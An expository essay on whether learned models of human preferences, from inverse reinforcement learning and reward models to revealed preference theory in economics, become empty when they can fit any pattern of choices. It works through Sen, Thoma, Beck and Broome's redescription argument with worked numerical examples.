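# Do learned models of human preferences become empty when they fit every choice?

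## What preference learning is and why it might be empty

Preference learning is a family of methods that use people's choices to infer what they want. In this literature, a preference is a ranking of one option above another, such as tea over coffee. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices to predict what people will buy. AI researchers do it to give a machine its goal. Nobody has managed to write down everything that a capable machine's goal should include, so researchers plan to have the machine learn it from human behaviour.

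Some critics suspect that preference learning is empty because, with enough ingenuity, one can find a preference to match any choice, wise or foolish. If so, "she chose it because she preferred it" seems to add nothing to "she chose it", and a machine built to serve such preferences cannot detect a person's mistakes.

The suspicion predates its use against AI. Economists use the term *revealed preference* for a preference they attribute to someone based on that person's choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposal was highly influential at the time, but economists have largely not followed it. Whether a preference is something in the mind or only a pattern in choices is still disputed.

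### Policies, utilities and rewards

Three technical terms recur throughout the subject, and one example can illustrate them all. Ana goes to work each morning by bicycle or bus.

Her *policy* is a description of what she does in every situation. She cycles on dry mornings and takes the bus on wet ones. A policy doesn't include reasons, so hers would be the same whether she took the bus because she hated rain or because her employer paid her fare on wet days.

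A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes she prefers. Suppose arriving dry after a ride is worth 3 to her, arriving by bus 1, and arriving soaked −2. On a morning with a one-in-five chance of rain, the bicycle has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2, which is higher than the bus's 1. At even odds of rain, it drops to 0.5, and the bus is the better choice. This way of describing her choices rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. As Russell (2022) summarises it in *If We Succeed*, anyone whose preferences have certain properties can be viewed as maximising the expected value of some utility function. One such property is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

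A *reward function* gives a number to each action in each situation, and the numbers add up over time. Suppose Ana spends a miserable hour on Sunday mending a puncture, at a reward of −4. She then cycles on four dry days at a reward of 3 each, where the bus would have brought 1 each, so she gains 8 in total, twice what she lost on Sunday. An observer who looked at Sunday alone would miss this gain and find her behaviour odd.

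### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply the reward function and the machine learns a policy that collects as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring the reward function from behaviour. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to 1998 and to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who later refined it with Andrew Ng.

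To infer Ana's preferences, an observer records the weather and what she does on fifty mornings. The observer then takes a candidate reward function, works out what someone with those rewards would do, and compares the result with the record. If Ana loved cycling in all weathers, or cared only about saving the fare, she would have cycled every day, and she did not. A reward function that makes cycling pleasant and getting wet unpleasant yields the recorded behaviour, so the observer keeps it. Real algorithms search over enormous numbers of candidates and must choose among those that fit the record. The earliest methods, by Ng and Russell and then by Pieter Abbeel and Ng, picked the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

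*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives several reasons for a machine to learn a person's reward function rather than simply copy their policy. The machine may have to outperform the person, act in a new environment, or be interpretable, and a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy is. Suppose that Ana moves to a town where the cycle path has a roof. A machine that had copied her policy would still put her on the bus whenever it rained, while one that had learned her reward function would put her on the bicycle.

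Every such inference assumes something about how people get from what they want to what they do. A person's *decision rule* is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a planner, and they write that a planner *p* applied to a reward function *R* yields a policy, *p*(*R*) = π. The observer sees only π. In the fifty-morning example, the observer took one decision rule for granted, that Ana does whatever brings her the most reward.

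### Reward models and the Boltzmann formula

People do not reliably do what is best by their own lights, so most AI researchers assume something weaker than perfect rationality. The usual choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. On this assumption people choose better options more often, but not always. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, whose own view is that AI should answer to norms and not to preferences, write it as follows:

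P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability that a person makes choice *c* is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected utility, where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, all options are equally likely. As β approaches infinity, the probability that the person picks the best option approaches 1.

With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to what statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

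P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [U(A) − U(B)]))

If A has a utility of 2 and B a utility of 1, the person chooses A about 73 per cent of the time with β = 1 and about 95 per cent with β = 3. Only the gap between the utilities matters, so utilities of 102 and 101 would give the same percentages. Gaps also add up, so if a third option C has a utility of 0, the person should choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time with β = 1.

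Developers use this two-option formula to train *reward models*, networks that predict which of two outputs people will prefer. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes the training data as a set of triples, each containing two stretches of behaviour and a label, 1 or 0, showing which one the human chose. With a chatbot, the two stretches are two answers to the same request.

During training, the network gives each answer a score, and the formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the rater will choose the first. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the answer the rater chose, so it is about 0.31 if that probability was 73 per cent and about 1.31 if it was 27 per cent. The training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over the whole data set. If raters choose A over B in three comparisons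 out of four, the penalty is lowest when the gap is about 1.1, where the formula gives 75 per cent. Once the reward model is ready, developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The formula does not specify what people respond to when they compare two stretches of behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that nearly all recent work assumed that people respond to the sum of rewards within each stretch. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another shows a speeding car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because it contains no damage, yet most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond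 instead to *regret*, the value that someone loses, under their own reward function, by not acting in the best way.

### Russell's three principles

Inverse reinforcement learning began as a technique, and Russell made it part of a general proposal for safe AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the proposal's three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell and colleagues turned these principles into a formal model, the assistance game, in which an AI serves a person's reward function without initially knowing it.

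"Preferences" and "behaviour" both have a very wide sense here. In the book, preferences cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and the machine has to give at least a little probability to every logically possible preference. In *If We Succeed*, Russell describes them as preferences among lotteries over complete futures, meaning that a person ranks whole courses of events together with their probabilities. Behaviour includes commands, requests, inaction, artifacts and social structures. Russell told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that it "means everything humans do and have done in the past", including every film and television broadcast.

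Russell has also explained why the principles refer to preferences rather than values. In a passage from the book, reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, he complains that the word "values" makes readers think engineers will install a moral code in the machine. The more modest aim is for machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and there could be billions of separate models, one per person.

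### The trivialisation worry

The breadth that makes the proposal attractive also exposes it to attack. If preferences may concern anything, and all behaviour counts as evidence of them, it is not obvious what behaviour could ever count against a claim about what someone prefers. The objection, here called the *trivialisation worry*, has four premises:

1. Designers define the AI's objective as the preferences that best fit people's choices.
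2. The models that they allow can fit any choices.
3. What fits any choices explains none.
4. An objective that can never call a choice mistaken cannot guide an AI.

Premise (1) closely describes a reward model, because a reward model is defined as the scoring of outputs that best predicts the raters' choices. The premise is stronger than Russell's third principle, which treats behaviour as the source of information about preferences but does not define preferences by behaviour.

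A formal result supports premise (2). Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any policy and any reward function, some decision rule produces that policy from that reward function. An observer who sets no limits on how irrational Ana may be can therefore attribute any wants to her.

Premise (3) is a claim about a model's *explanatory content*, meaning the possible choices that would show the model to be wrong. "Ana cycles when it is dry" has explanatory content because Ana taking the bus on a dry morning would refute it. But if whatever Ana does counts as what she prefers, no choice could refute "Ana does what she prefers", so it has no explanatory content.

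Premise (4) concerns *normative content*, a model's ability to distinguish choices that were mistakes from choices that were not. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell gives the example of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo. An observer who assumes that Lee was perfectly rational can explain his losing moves only by concluding that he wanted to lose. An assistant relying on that explanation would presumably help him lose faster.

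Two conclusions follow, which critics often treat as one. The explanatory conclusion, from (2) and (3), is that learned preferences give no information about why people choose as they do. The normative conclusion, from (1), (2) and (4), is that learned preferences are useless as a goal for an AI. The normative conclusion also needs the unstated assumption that the model fits each choice *as the best one by the chooser's own preferences*, because a model that can attribute a choice to a slip still allows for mistakes.

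Either conclusion can be true without the other. A model that correctly predicts that a smoker will have a cigarette after every meal and none in between has explanatory content, because it rules out a great deal of behaviour. But if it treats each cigarette as what the smoker most wants, it can't represent the possibility that the smoker might be making a mistake. Another model assumes that Ana always wants to cycle and takes the bus only through error. It can classify her choices as mistakes, but it rules out no behaviour, because the observer may posit an error on any morning she takes the bus.

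### Three senses of fit

In these premises, "fit" refers to three different properties. Suppose an observer records how Ana travelled on five mornings. She cycled on the three dry ones and took the bus on the two wet ones. With two options each morning, there are 32 possible records.

One property a model can have is that it fits every observed choice. Suppose a weather model gives Ana one ranking of bicycle and bus for dry mornings and another for wet ones, while a calendar model gives her a separate ranking for each date. Both fit her record perfectly. A perfect fit only describes how a model relates to one particular record, so it doesn't distinguish these two models.

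Premise (2) is about whether a model can fit any choices whatever, which is a property it has before any data come in. Leaving ties aside, the weather model can produce only 4 of the 32 records and would have been refuted by any of the other 28, while the calendar model can produce all 32. Boltzmann models have to be tested on frequencies, because at any finite β they give every choice a nonzero probability. For instance, a person who picks A over B and B over C 73 per cent of the time but mostly picks C over A could count against such a model.

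Fitting the data in only one way is a different property, which researchers call identifiability. In the setting Knox and colleagues study, a preference model is identifiable if unlimited data generated by it would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour. A model can be fully determined by the data and still be empty. In the calendar model, Ana's record fixes her ranking for every date, yet the model would have fitted anything she did. The weather model could easily have failed, but the record doesn't determine her rewards. On a dry morning, rewards of 3 for cycling and 1 for the bus fit the record no better than 30 and 29.

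Armstrong and Mindermann, building on earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, separate three sources of this openness, which matter to different degrees. First, adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes their values but not their ranking, which is harmless. Second, one environment is sometimes too narrow to show which of two rewards a person is pursuing. Watching the same person elsewhere then helps, as with Ana and the covered cycle path. Third, we may not know the person's decision rule, and in that case more observation may not help. A record of every morning of Ana's life would not by itself show whether she wants to stay dry and acts sensibly, or wants to get wet and is very bad at achieving it.

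## Whether "preferred" means anything more than "chosen"

Someone could deny that a complete record of Ana's mornings leaves open what she wants, on the grounds that what she prefers is simply what she chooses. Premise (1), in its strictest form, takes this view. It defines a person's preferences as the ones that best fit their choices. Economists tried such a definition long before anyone thought of using it in a machine, and philosophers of economics still disagree about whether it works.

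### Samuelson's programme

In the 1930s, economists explained what people buy by supposing that each consumer ranks bundles of goods, though nobody could observe this ranking. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), most economists thought utility could not be measured, and Samuelson concluded that economics had a weak empirical basis. In a 1938 paper, he criticized the standard assumption that the more of one good people give up, the more of another they need to make up for each further unit. He asked why anyone should believe this, except that it leads to plausible-looking demand curves. If that is the only reason, the argument is circular. He found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in even the most modern work and set out to remove them.

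He replaced them with a condition that refers only to baskets of goods, prices and budgets, not to anything in the shopper's mind. If a shopper buys basket B when she could have afforded basket C, then whenever she buys C, she must be unable to afford B. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference.

In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened Samuelson's condition and showed that the result had the same implications for demand as the old theory of preference rankings. A shopper who meets the stronger condition behaves as if she were maximising some utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices. As Beck tells it, Samuelson's programme began as an attempt to rid economics of utility but ended up supplying the tools for deriving utility functions from choices. Economists now use those tools much as an AI designer would,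 estimating a utility function from observed choices and then working out what would maximise it in new situations.

### Definition or evidence

The label "revealed preference theory" covers this toolkit, but it also covers two philosophical claims, which Beck distinguishes. One is that economists should use only choices as evidence, which rules out questionnaires and brain scans. The other is that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, which "she prefers X to Y" describes concisely. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this second claim behaviourism. Its rival, mentalism, treats preferences as real things that can't be seen, like electrons.

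Behaviourism about economics is less strange than it sounds, because it covers only how economists use the word "prefer" in their work. An economist who holds this view can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean, like anyone else, that she likes it better.

The two claims lead to different conclusions when someone makes an unexpected choice. Suppose Ana takes the bus on a dry Tuesday. An observer who treats choices as evidence becomes a little less sure that she prefers cycling, but may still conclude that she does and that she had misread the forecast. For an observer who defines preference as choice, taking the bus settles that she preferred it that morning. Russell treats behaviour as a source of information, as the first observer does, while training a reward model is closer to the second observer's approach.

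### Sen's charge of definitional egoism

The best-known attack on the definition comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who points out in *Rational Fools* (1977) that one can define a person's interests so that everything she does furthers them. If she picks x and rejects y, she has "revealed" a preference for x. Her utility is a set of numbers that represents such preferences, so x gets the higher number, and she has maximised her utility. This holds whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Sen calls this definitional egoism and notes that Joseph Butler was already preaching against the idea in the 1720s.

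Sen calls the result "a remarkably mute theory", since it explains behaviour by preferences that are themselves defined by behaviour. This is the original trivialisation worry, and it is justified as long as the question is about one choice.

Sen nevertheless agreed with Samuelson that the theory has content, because it requires a person's choices to be consistent with one another, and they might not be. If a person picks x over y on Monday and y over x on Tuesday, the theorist can't assign her any ranking. But in 1977 Sen doubted whether anybody could use this requirement to test the theory in practice. Someone who chooses cake one day and pie the next may just like variety, and tastes also change with time. He guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some who thought it plainly false.

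Sen (1993) later took the argument further in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, arguing that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the person's objectives or values. A guest who takes an apple from a full bowl but leaves the last one seems inconsistent until we learn that she doesn't want to look greedy. If Sen is right, even the part of the theory that has content depends for it on information that the strict definition was meant to exclude.

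### Sympathy and commitment

*Rational Fools* summarises an argument from an earlier paper, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). The argument is that defining preference as choice presumes too little, because there are other ways to learn what people prefer, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one. In a passage that appears in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complains that economists use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices, and says that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

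Sen separates preference from choice mainly by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. Osmani explains in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* that a person has sympathy, in this sense, when other people's welfare affects her own. She can still pursue her own welfare single-mindedly, since other people's happiness is now part of it. Commitment means acting on a consideration that limits the pursuit of one's own goals.

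Suppose Ana lends her brother her bicycle. She may do it out of sympathy, because his enjoyment pleases her more than a ride would, or out of commitment, because she promised, although she would be happier riding it herself. The recorded choice is the same either way, and a theorist who defines preference as choice will say in both cases that she preferred to lend it. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about what she would do if her brother still wanted the bicycle but released her from any promise. She would still lend it if she were acting out of sympathy, but would ride it herself if only the promise had held her back.

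One could still count commitment as part of welfare by supposing that Ana gets satisfaction from keeping her word. Osmani reports Sen's answer that people often act on a commitment because they feel they ought to, and value it beyond any satisfaction it brings. They may make great personal sacrifices for it.

Sen also holds that a committed person may act on goals that are not her own. The philosopher Philip Pettit finds this hard to make sense of, because he takes acting intentionally to mean acting for the sake of some goal, given what one believes. If Ana hands over the bicycle in order to keep her promise, then keeping her promise is one of her goals, at least at that moment. Pettit accepts that people adjust their goals out of regard for others, but he has difficulty seeing how an intentional action could serve none of the agent's own goals. A defender of Sen might reply that the promise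 is a rule about how Ana may pursue her goals, much as the rules of chess constrain a player without being among her goals.

Pettit seems to be right about intentional action in general, but the point does not justify the definition. It makes "goal" cover promises as well as pleasures, and which goals Ana has and how much each matters to her is still a substantive question. A learned reward function could include a term for broken promises, but we could not infer the size of that term from Saturday's loan.

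### Choices that rest on false beliefs

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, defines a preference as a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, including promises. He denies that preference, even in this broad sense, is the same as choice, because choice also depends on belief.

Beck illustrates the argument with an example of Thoma's. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste because she mistakes it for avocado cream. An observer who infers her preferences from her choice alone will conclude that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful, and will wrongly predict what she does at the next meal. If she had known it was wasabi, she would have chosen differently, though her preferences would have been the same. If preferences were nothing but choices, knowing her choice should have been enough to know her preferences.

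Inferring beliefs from behaviour as well does not help, because, as Beck notes, that requires already knowing the person's preferences. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, Sam may love wasabi and know what it is, or love avocado and mistake the wasabi for it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is similar, in that the same behaviour fits different preferences when they are paired with different decision rules.

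The prisoner's dilemma in game theory raises a related problem. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. From best to worst, each ranks the outcomes as defecting while the other cooperates, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating while the other defects. This ranking explains why both defect, since each does better by defecting whatever the other does. But neither player can choose among the four outcomes, because each outcome depends partly on the other's move. So no choice they make directly expresses the preferences that explain why they defect.

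Economists often say that people chose something because they preferred it. Hausman and others also object that if the preference is the choice, this amounts to saying that the choice caused itself.

### The defence of revealed preference

Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) grants that beliefs matter but argues that this is a small concession. On her account, economists need some facts about the mind to describe the options a person takes herself to have, but they can still treat preference as a pattern in her choices among those options. Beck sets out Thoma's two conditions: the description of an option should agree with what the person believes about it, and it should include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change what she chooses. Under these conditions, Sam chose "eating what I take to be avocado cream", so we need not attribute a taste for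 wasabi to her.

Thoma thinks this restraint has advantages. Economists don't have to wait for psychologists to settle how people decide, and the theory can apply to any agent whose choices show the right pattern, however it makes them. She also doubts that the mental rankings her opponents describe exist. Thoma (2021) gives the example of a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To make the two choices consistent, a theorist has to rank finely described options such as "tea before a meeting" and "coffee on a quiet day". But on the quiet day she just wanted coffee, and needn't have thought about meetings at all.

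Vredenburgh (2019) answers the circularity charge differently in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*. She argues that two objections, that a choice can't explain itself and that revealed preferences leave out the causes of choice, depend on a view of explanation that economists should reject. On the unificationist view she recommends, we explain things by bringing many of them under a few patterns. A model with one ranking for dry mornings and one for wet ones covers all fifty of Ana's journeys to work, so on this view it helps to explain each of them, even though it names no cause.

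Vredenburgh (2023) goes further in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, arguing that preferences can be causes even if they are only dispositions to behave in certain ways. Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Agents from two groups occupy squares on a grid. An agent stays put if at least a certain share of its neighbours belong to its own group, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square that meets this threshold. When the groups are about the same size and have the same threshold, the grid stays mixed if the threshold is below a third and becomes segregated if it is above.

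The threshold is a rule of behaviour, and changing it changes the outcome, which is what many philosophers require of a cause. The pattern is the same whether agents move because of racism or because they want a few familiar faces nearby. Vredenburgh concludes that when many motives would produce the same behaviour, the disposition explains the pattern better than any of the motives does. Hausman would object that the agents must at least have beliefs about who their neighbours are. Vredenburgh replies that this does not show that only a mental state could combine with those beliefs to produce a move.

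She makes one concession that matters a good deal for AI. She allows that a psychological explanation is usually better at explaining why one person chose one thing, because knowing someone's reasons also helps to explain how they will choose among new options. A revealed preference does not extend to new options.

Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, questions whether the two sides differ as much as they think. Many mentalists are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role in relation to a person's inputs, outputs and other mental states. Clarke argues that functionalist hypotheses about preference reduce to hypotheses about dispositions to respond to given inputs with given outputs. To prevent this, functionalists would have to put unwelcome restrictions on what counts as a cognitive variable.

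### Beck's rebuttals

Beck rejects all of these defences. He argues that functionalists also get the advantages of not looking inside the agent, because they too leave open what plays the causal role. They can also accept that the coffee drinker never thinks about meetings on a quiet day. Her preference is then the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, and she need not be conscious of all of it.

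Beck replies that Thoma's treatment of belief brings preferences back under another name. Her second condition requires the economist to include a feature whenever it would change the person's choice. The obvious reason it would do so, Beck says, is that the person's preferences are sensitive to it. An economist who follows Thoma's rule and one who openly asks what the person cares about would therefore look for the same information. This is a good objection to the claim that Thoma has done without preferences, but it also lends some support to Clarke. If both economists collect the same facts and make the same predictions, what they call those facts matters less than either side suggests.

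Beck argues against the idea that behavioural preferences cause choices by asking what would happen if we changed one choice and nothing else. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, and so also prefers a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. If an experimenter forces her hand towards the tea, whatever produces her choices is unchanged, and she will still pick the coin toss for coffee. To change both choices, the experimenter would have to change whatever produces them. That seems right, and it counts against treating one choice as the cause of another. It has less force against Vredenburgh's later paper, in which the cause is a standing disposition and not any particular choice.

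A behaviourist may also try to restate claims about preferences as claims about context, of the form "in these circumstances, she chooses that". Beck answers with the philosopher Francesco Guala's story of two men who give nothing towards a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Their choice is the same, but if the neighbours started to contribute, Tony would presumably join in and Vince would not. Tony's regret is evidence that he would, even before any neighbour contributes. A behaviourist can include the two men's expectations in the description of their circumstances, but Beck thinks that this brings back the psychology the behaviourist was trying to avoid, and leaves no simple explanation of why regret should be evidence of anything.

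To make his positive case, Beck returns to the coffee drinker. Suppose we watch her only on days without meetings. She has coffee every time, so we give her a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function perfectly summarizes what she did, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism that produces her choices, because that mechanism would give her tea before a meeting. Beck therefore thinks that preferences covering large sets of choices do explain something, since they rule out any mechanism that could not have produced the whole set. He admits that citing a preference explains very little about one choice by one person.

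### What a machine needs in order to predict

Each of these positions avoids circularity for a different notion of preference. Samuelson's programme treats preferences as rankings that summarise many choices, which is not circular because the choices might have been inconsistent. For Thoma, preferences are patterns in what a person does or would do, among options described as that person sees them, and attributing a preference can be mistaken if the person departs from the pattern. In Vredenburgh's first paper, preferences are patterns that unify many choices without causing them, and in her second they are dispositions that help to cause large-scale results. Clarke's argument, if it succeeds, gives functionalists and believers in dispositions much the same notion. For Beck, preferences are states that cause choices. None of these accounts makes "she chose it because she preferred it" informative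 when the only evidence is a single choice.

Inverse reinforcement learning needs more than a summary of past choices, which would fail in the town with the covered cycle path. It has to separate what Ana values in the journey, such as staying dry and enjoying the ride, from what she believes about the route. She will keep taking the bus until somebody tells her about the roof, and then she will cycle, even though her preferences haven't changed.

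Thoma's version can handle this case, because "a ride on which I expect to stay dry" is an option that Ana has often chosen. It has more trouble if the town also offers a covered rickshaw that is dry, slow and expensive, a combination Ana has never faced. To predict what she will do, the machine needs a hypothesis about how much each feature matters to her and how they add up, and that hypothesis goes beyond any pattern in her past choices. Because the hypothesis may be false, it isn't empty.

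So the method needs preferences that are about the consequences of actions, stay fairly stable when beliefs and surroundings change, and affect behaviour without being identical to it. They can be robust dispositions rather than conscious judgements, and on that point the defenders of revealed preference have the stronger argument. But then the preferences that best fit the record are an estimate of the actual preferences, which could be different, so premise (1) is wrong to treat the best fit as a definition.

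Confusing "chosen" with "preferred" can lead to errors in reward models. Suppose a rater chooses one of two answers because it cites a study, not realising that the study doesn't exist. She is in the same position as Sam with the wasabi. Training a reward model to fit her label raises the score of an answer with an invented source, although she wanted a real one.

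## Redescribing options until every choice is consistent

An estimate of someone's preferences is informative only if the person could have made choices that no preferences would fit. Sen thought inconsistent choices, such as cake over pie on Monday and pie over cake on Tuesday, would meet this condition. But a theorist can reply that the person was ranking four options: cake on Monday, pie on Monday, cake on Tuesday and pie on Tuesday, and chose consistently among them.

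*Redescription*, which decision theorists also call reindividuation, means splitting one option into several according to context, so that apparently inconsistent choices become consistent. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, it supports premise (2), that the models can fit any choices. Armstrong and Mindermann varied the decision rule until it produced the behaviour. A theorist who redescribes options instead keeps the assumption that people always choose what they rank highest, and changes the list of things they rank.

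### Maurice, the polite guest and Herb

The standard example comes from the philosopher John Broome. Filipović (2024) uses it in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* to test several proposals for limiting redescription.

Maurice is planning a holiday. Between home and Rome, he stays home, because sightseeing bores him. Between Rome and mountaineering, he goes to Rome, because mountains frighten him. But between home and mountaineering he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay home. (Going to Rome instead strikes him as cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into it.) With ≻ for "preferred to", his preferences are:

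home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

No utility function fits these, because the number for home would have to be larger than itself. Maurice has violated transitivity, yet he has a sensible reason for each choice. The usual remedy is to split "home" in two, according to whether staying there is cowardly:

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice

The cycle has gone, and utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit all three choices.

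A variant of Sen's polite guest has the same structure. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered both apples, she takes the small one and leaves the big one for her host. Hardly anyone would call her irrational, and her choices are consistent if "small apple, leaving the big one for the host" counts as a separate outcome that she ranks first.

Herb, an investor whom Filipović invented, is harder to defend. His only aim is a high return. He picks Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat. Asked why, he says that he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. The same treatment works on him:

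Fiat when the alternative is Renault ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen

This looks like an excuse. A Fiat share pays the same whichever other share Herb turned down, and he says the return is all he wants. The guest's politeness also lets us predict choices beyond the ones it was meant to explain. She should take the big apple when she is alone in her own kitchen, and if she took the small one, we would start to doubt that manners explained her other choices. Herb's feelings about Fiat give us no such prediction.

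### A recipe that removes any cycle

The same method can make anyone's choices consistent, not just Herb's. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a theorist can make these preferences consistent by splitting A into two options, ranking "A when the alternative is B" first and "A when the alternative is C" last.

When there are many options and overlapping cycles, it is easier to split every option at once by labelling it with the option it is offered against. Ten options make 45 pairs and therefore 90 labelled outcomes, each appearing in exactly one pair. The model assigns a utility of 1 to every chosen outcome and 0 to every rejected one. The person then always picks the outcome with the higher utility, and no two choices can conflict because they have no outcome in common. For larger menus, the label lists the whole menu, and if the person chooses differently from the same menu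 on another occasion, it also includes the date. The calendar model of Ana's journeys to work labelled "bicycle" and "bus" with the date in this way, so it could have fitted all 32 possible records.

### Broome's emptiness argument

Broome used this recipe against a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. Moderate Humeans hold that no preference is irrational by itself, however odd or self-destructive, and that reason forbids only preferences that are inconsistent with one another. On their view, consistency requirements such as transitivity are all there is to practical rationality. Broome's argument runs roughly as follows:

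1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences seem rational, but they run in a circle.
3. We can reconcile (1) with (2) by splitting "home" into two outcomes.
4. If we may split any outcome for any reason, we can remove every cycle, and transitivity forbids nothing.
5. To prevent this, we must either refuse to count some outcomes as different or require people to be indifferent between them.
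6. Both remedies condemn certain preferences in themselves, such as Herb's preference for one purchase of Fiat shares over another.
7. Moderate Humeans cannot condemn a preference in itself.

Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either become an extreme Humean, who accepts any pattern of choices, or stop being a Humean.

The same difficulty arises in preference learning. An engineer may want a machine to serve people's preferences without judging them, and require only that the preferences be consistent. This engineer is in much the same position as the moderate Humean, and steps (1) to (4) imply that the consistency requirement doesn't rule out any choices.

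### Attempts to limit redescription

Broome limits redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier, and it has to make one outcome better than the other. Staying home out of cowardice is worse than simply staying home, so Maurice may treat these as two outcomes. Herb presumably may not do the same with a Fiat share, because the share is no better when Renault was the alternative.

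Filipović offers a harder case than cowardice by changing Maurice's reason for staying home. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down real ones. Whether feeling silly is a justifier depends on whether it makes staying home worse. It is hard to see how to settle that without asking whether Maurice is reasonable to mind, which is what the justifier was supposed to determine. If silliness counts, Herb's hatred of Fiat should probably count too, since both are unpleasant feelings that a particular alternative causes. If it doesn't, Maurice may wonder why rationality requires him to pick the holiday he likes less. Filipović suspects that Broome would not accept silliness as a justifier but has little confidence in the guess, which shows how hard it is to tell what counts as one.

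James Dreier (1996) tries to rescue the Humean view by asking whether Maurice prefers home without cowardice to mountaineering. Maurice ought to, if he ranks home without cowardice above Rome and Rome above mountaineering. He can never face this choice, because staying home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative. Dreier calls such preferences non-practical, and thinks people can discover their own by imagination. If Maurice imagines the cowardice away and finds that he would stay home, his preferences are transitive. If he would still go mountaineering, they are circular, so transitivity still rules out some preferences.

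Filipović objects that Herb can pass this test too. Given his feelings, Herb would plausibly say that he prefers Fiat-as-an-alternative-to-Renault to Volkswagen, and this extra preference doesn't make the choices he actually faces any less circular. The objection seems slightly unfair to Dreier, because a person could sincerely fail the test, and a requirement that people can fail isn't empty. But only a person's answers could show that they fail it, because no choice open to Maurice or Herb would reveal a non-practical preference. A machine that learned from choices alone could therefore never apply the test, though one that could also ask questions might.

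Mamou (2020) denies that decision theory has to solve the problem. Mamou argues that anyone who applies the theory assumes the outcomes are described in every detail that matters to the chooser, so nothing is left to redescribe. Maurice is irrational if home, Rome and mountaineering are a complete description of his options, but if cowardice matters to him, that description was wrong from the start. Mamou leaves the question of which descriptions are right to a separate theory, because if a single theory covered both preferences and descriptions, we could never tell which of the two was at fault.

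There is good reason to separate the two questions, but doing so doesn't resolve the problem in Herb's case. Herb cares what he turned down, so his complete description has four outcomes, and on that description he is rational. If the separate theory rejects his description, then what matters to the chooser no longer decides which description to use, and only the separate theory keeps transitivity from being empty.

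In *On the Individuation of Choice Options*, Fumagalli (2020) addresses what he calls the trivialization challenge, along with related worries that redescription makes decision theory unfalsifiable and demands too much of decision theorists. Filipović sees little difference between Fumagalli's answers and those of Broome and Mamou on rational choice. If that is right, the objections to Broome's and Mamou's answers also apply to Fumagalli's.

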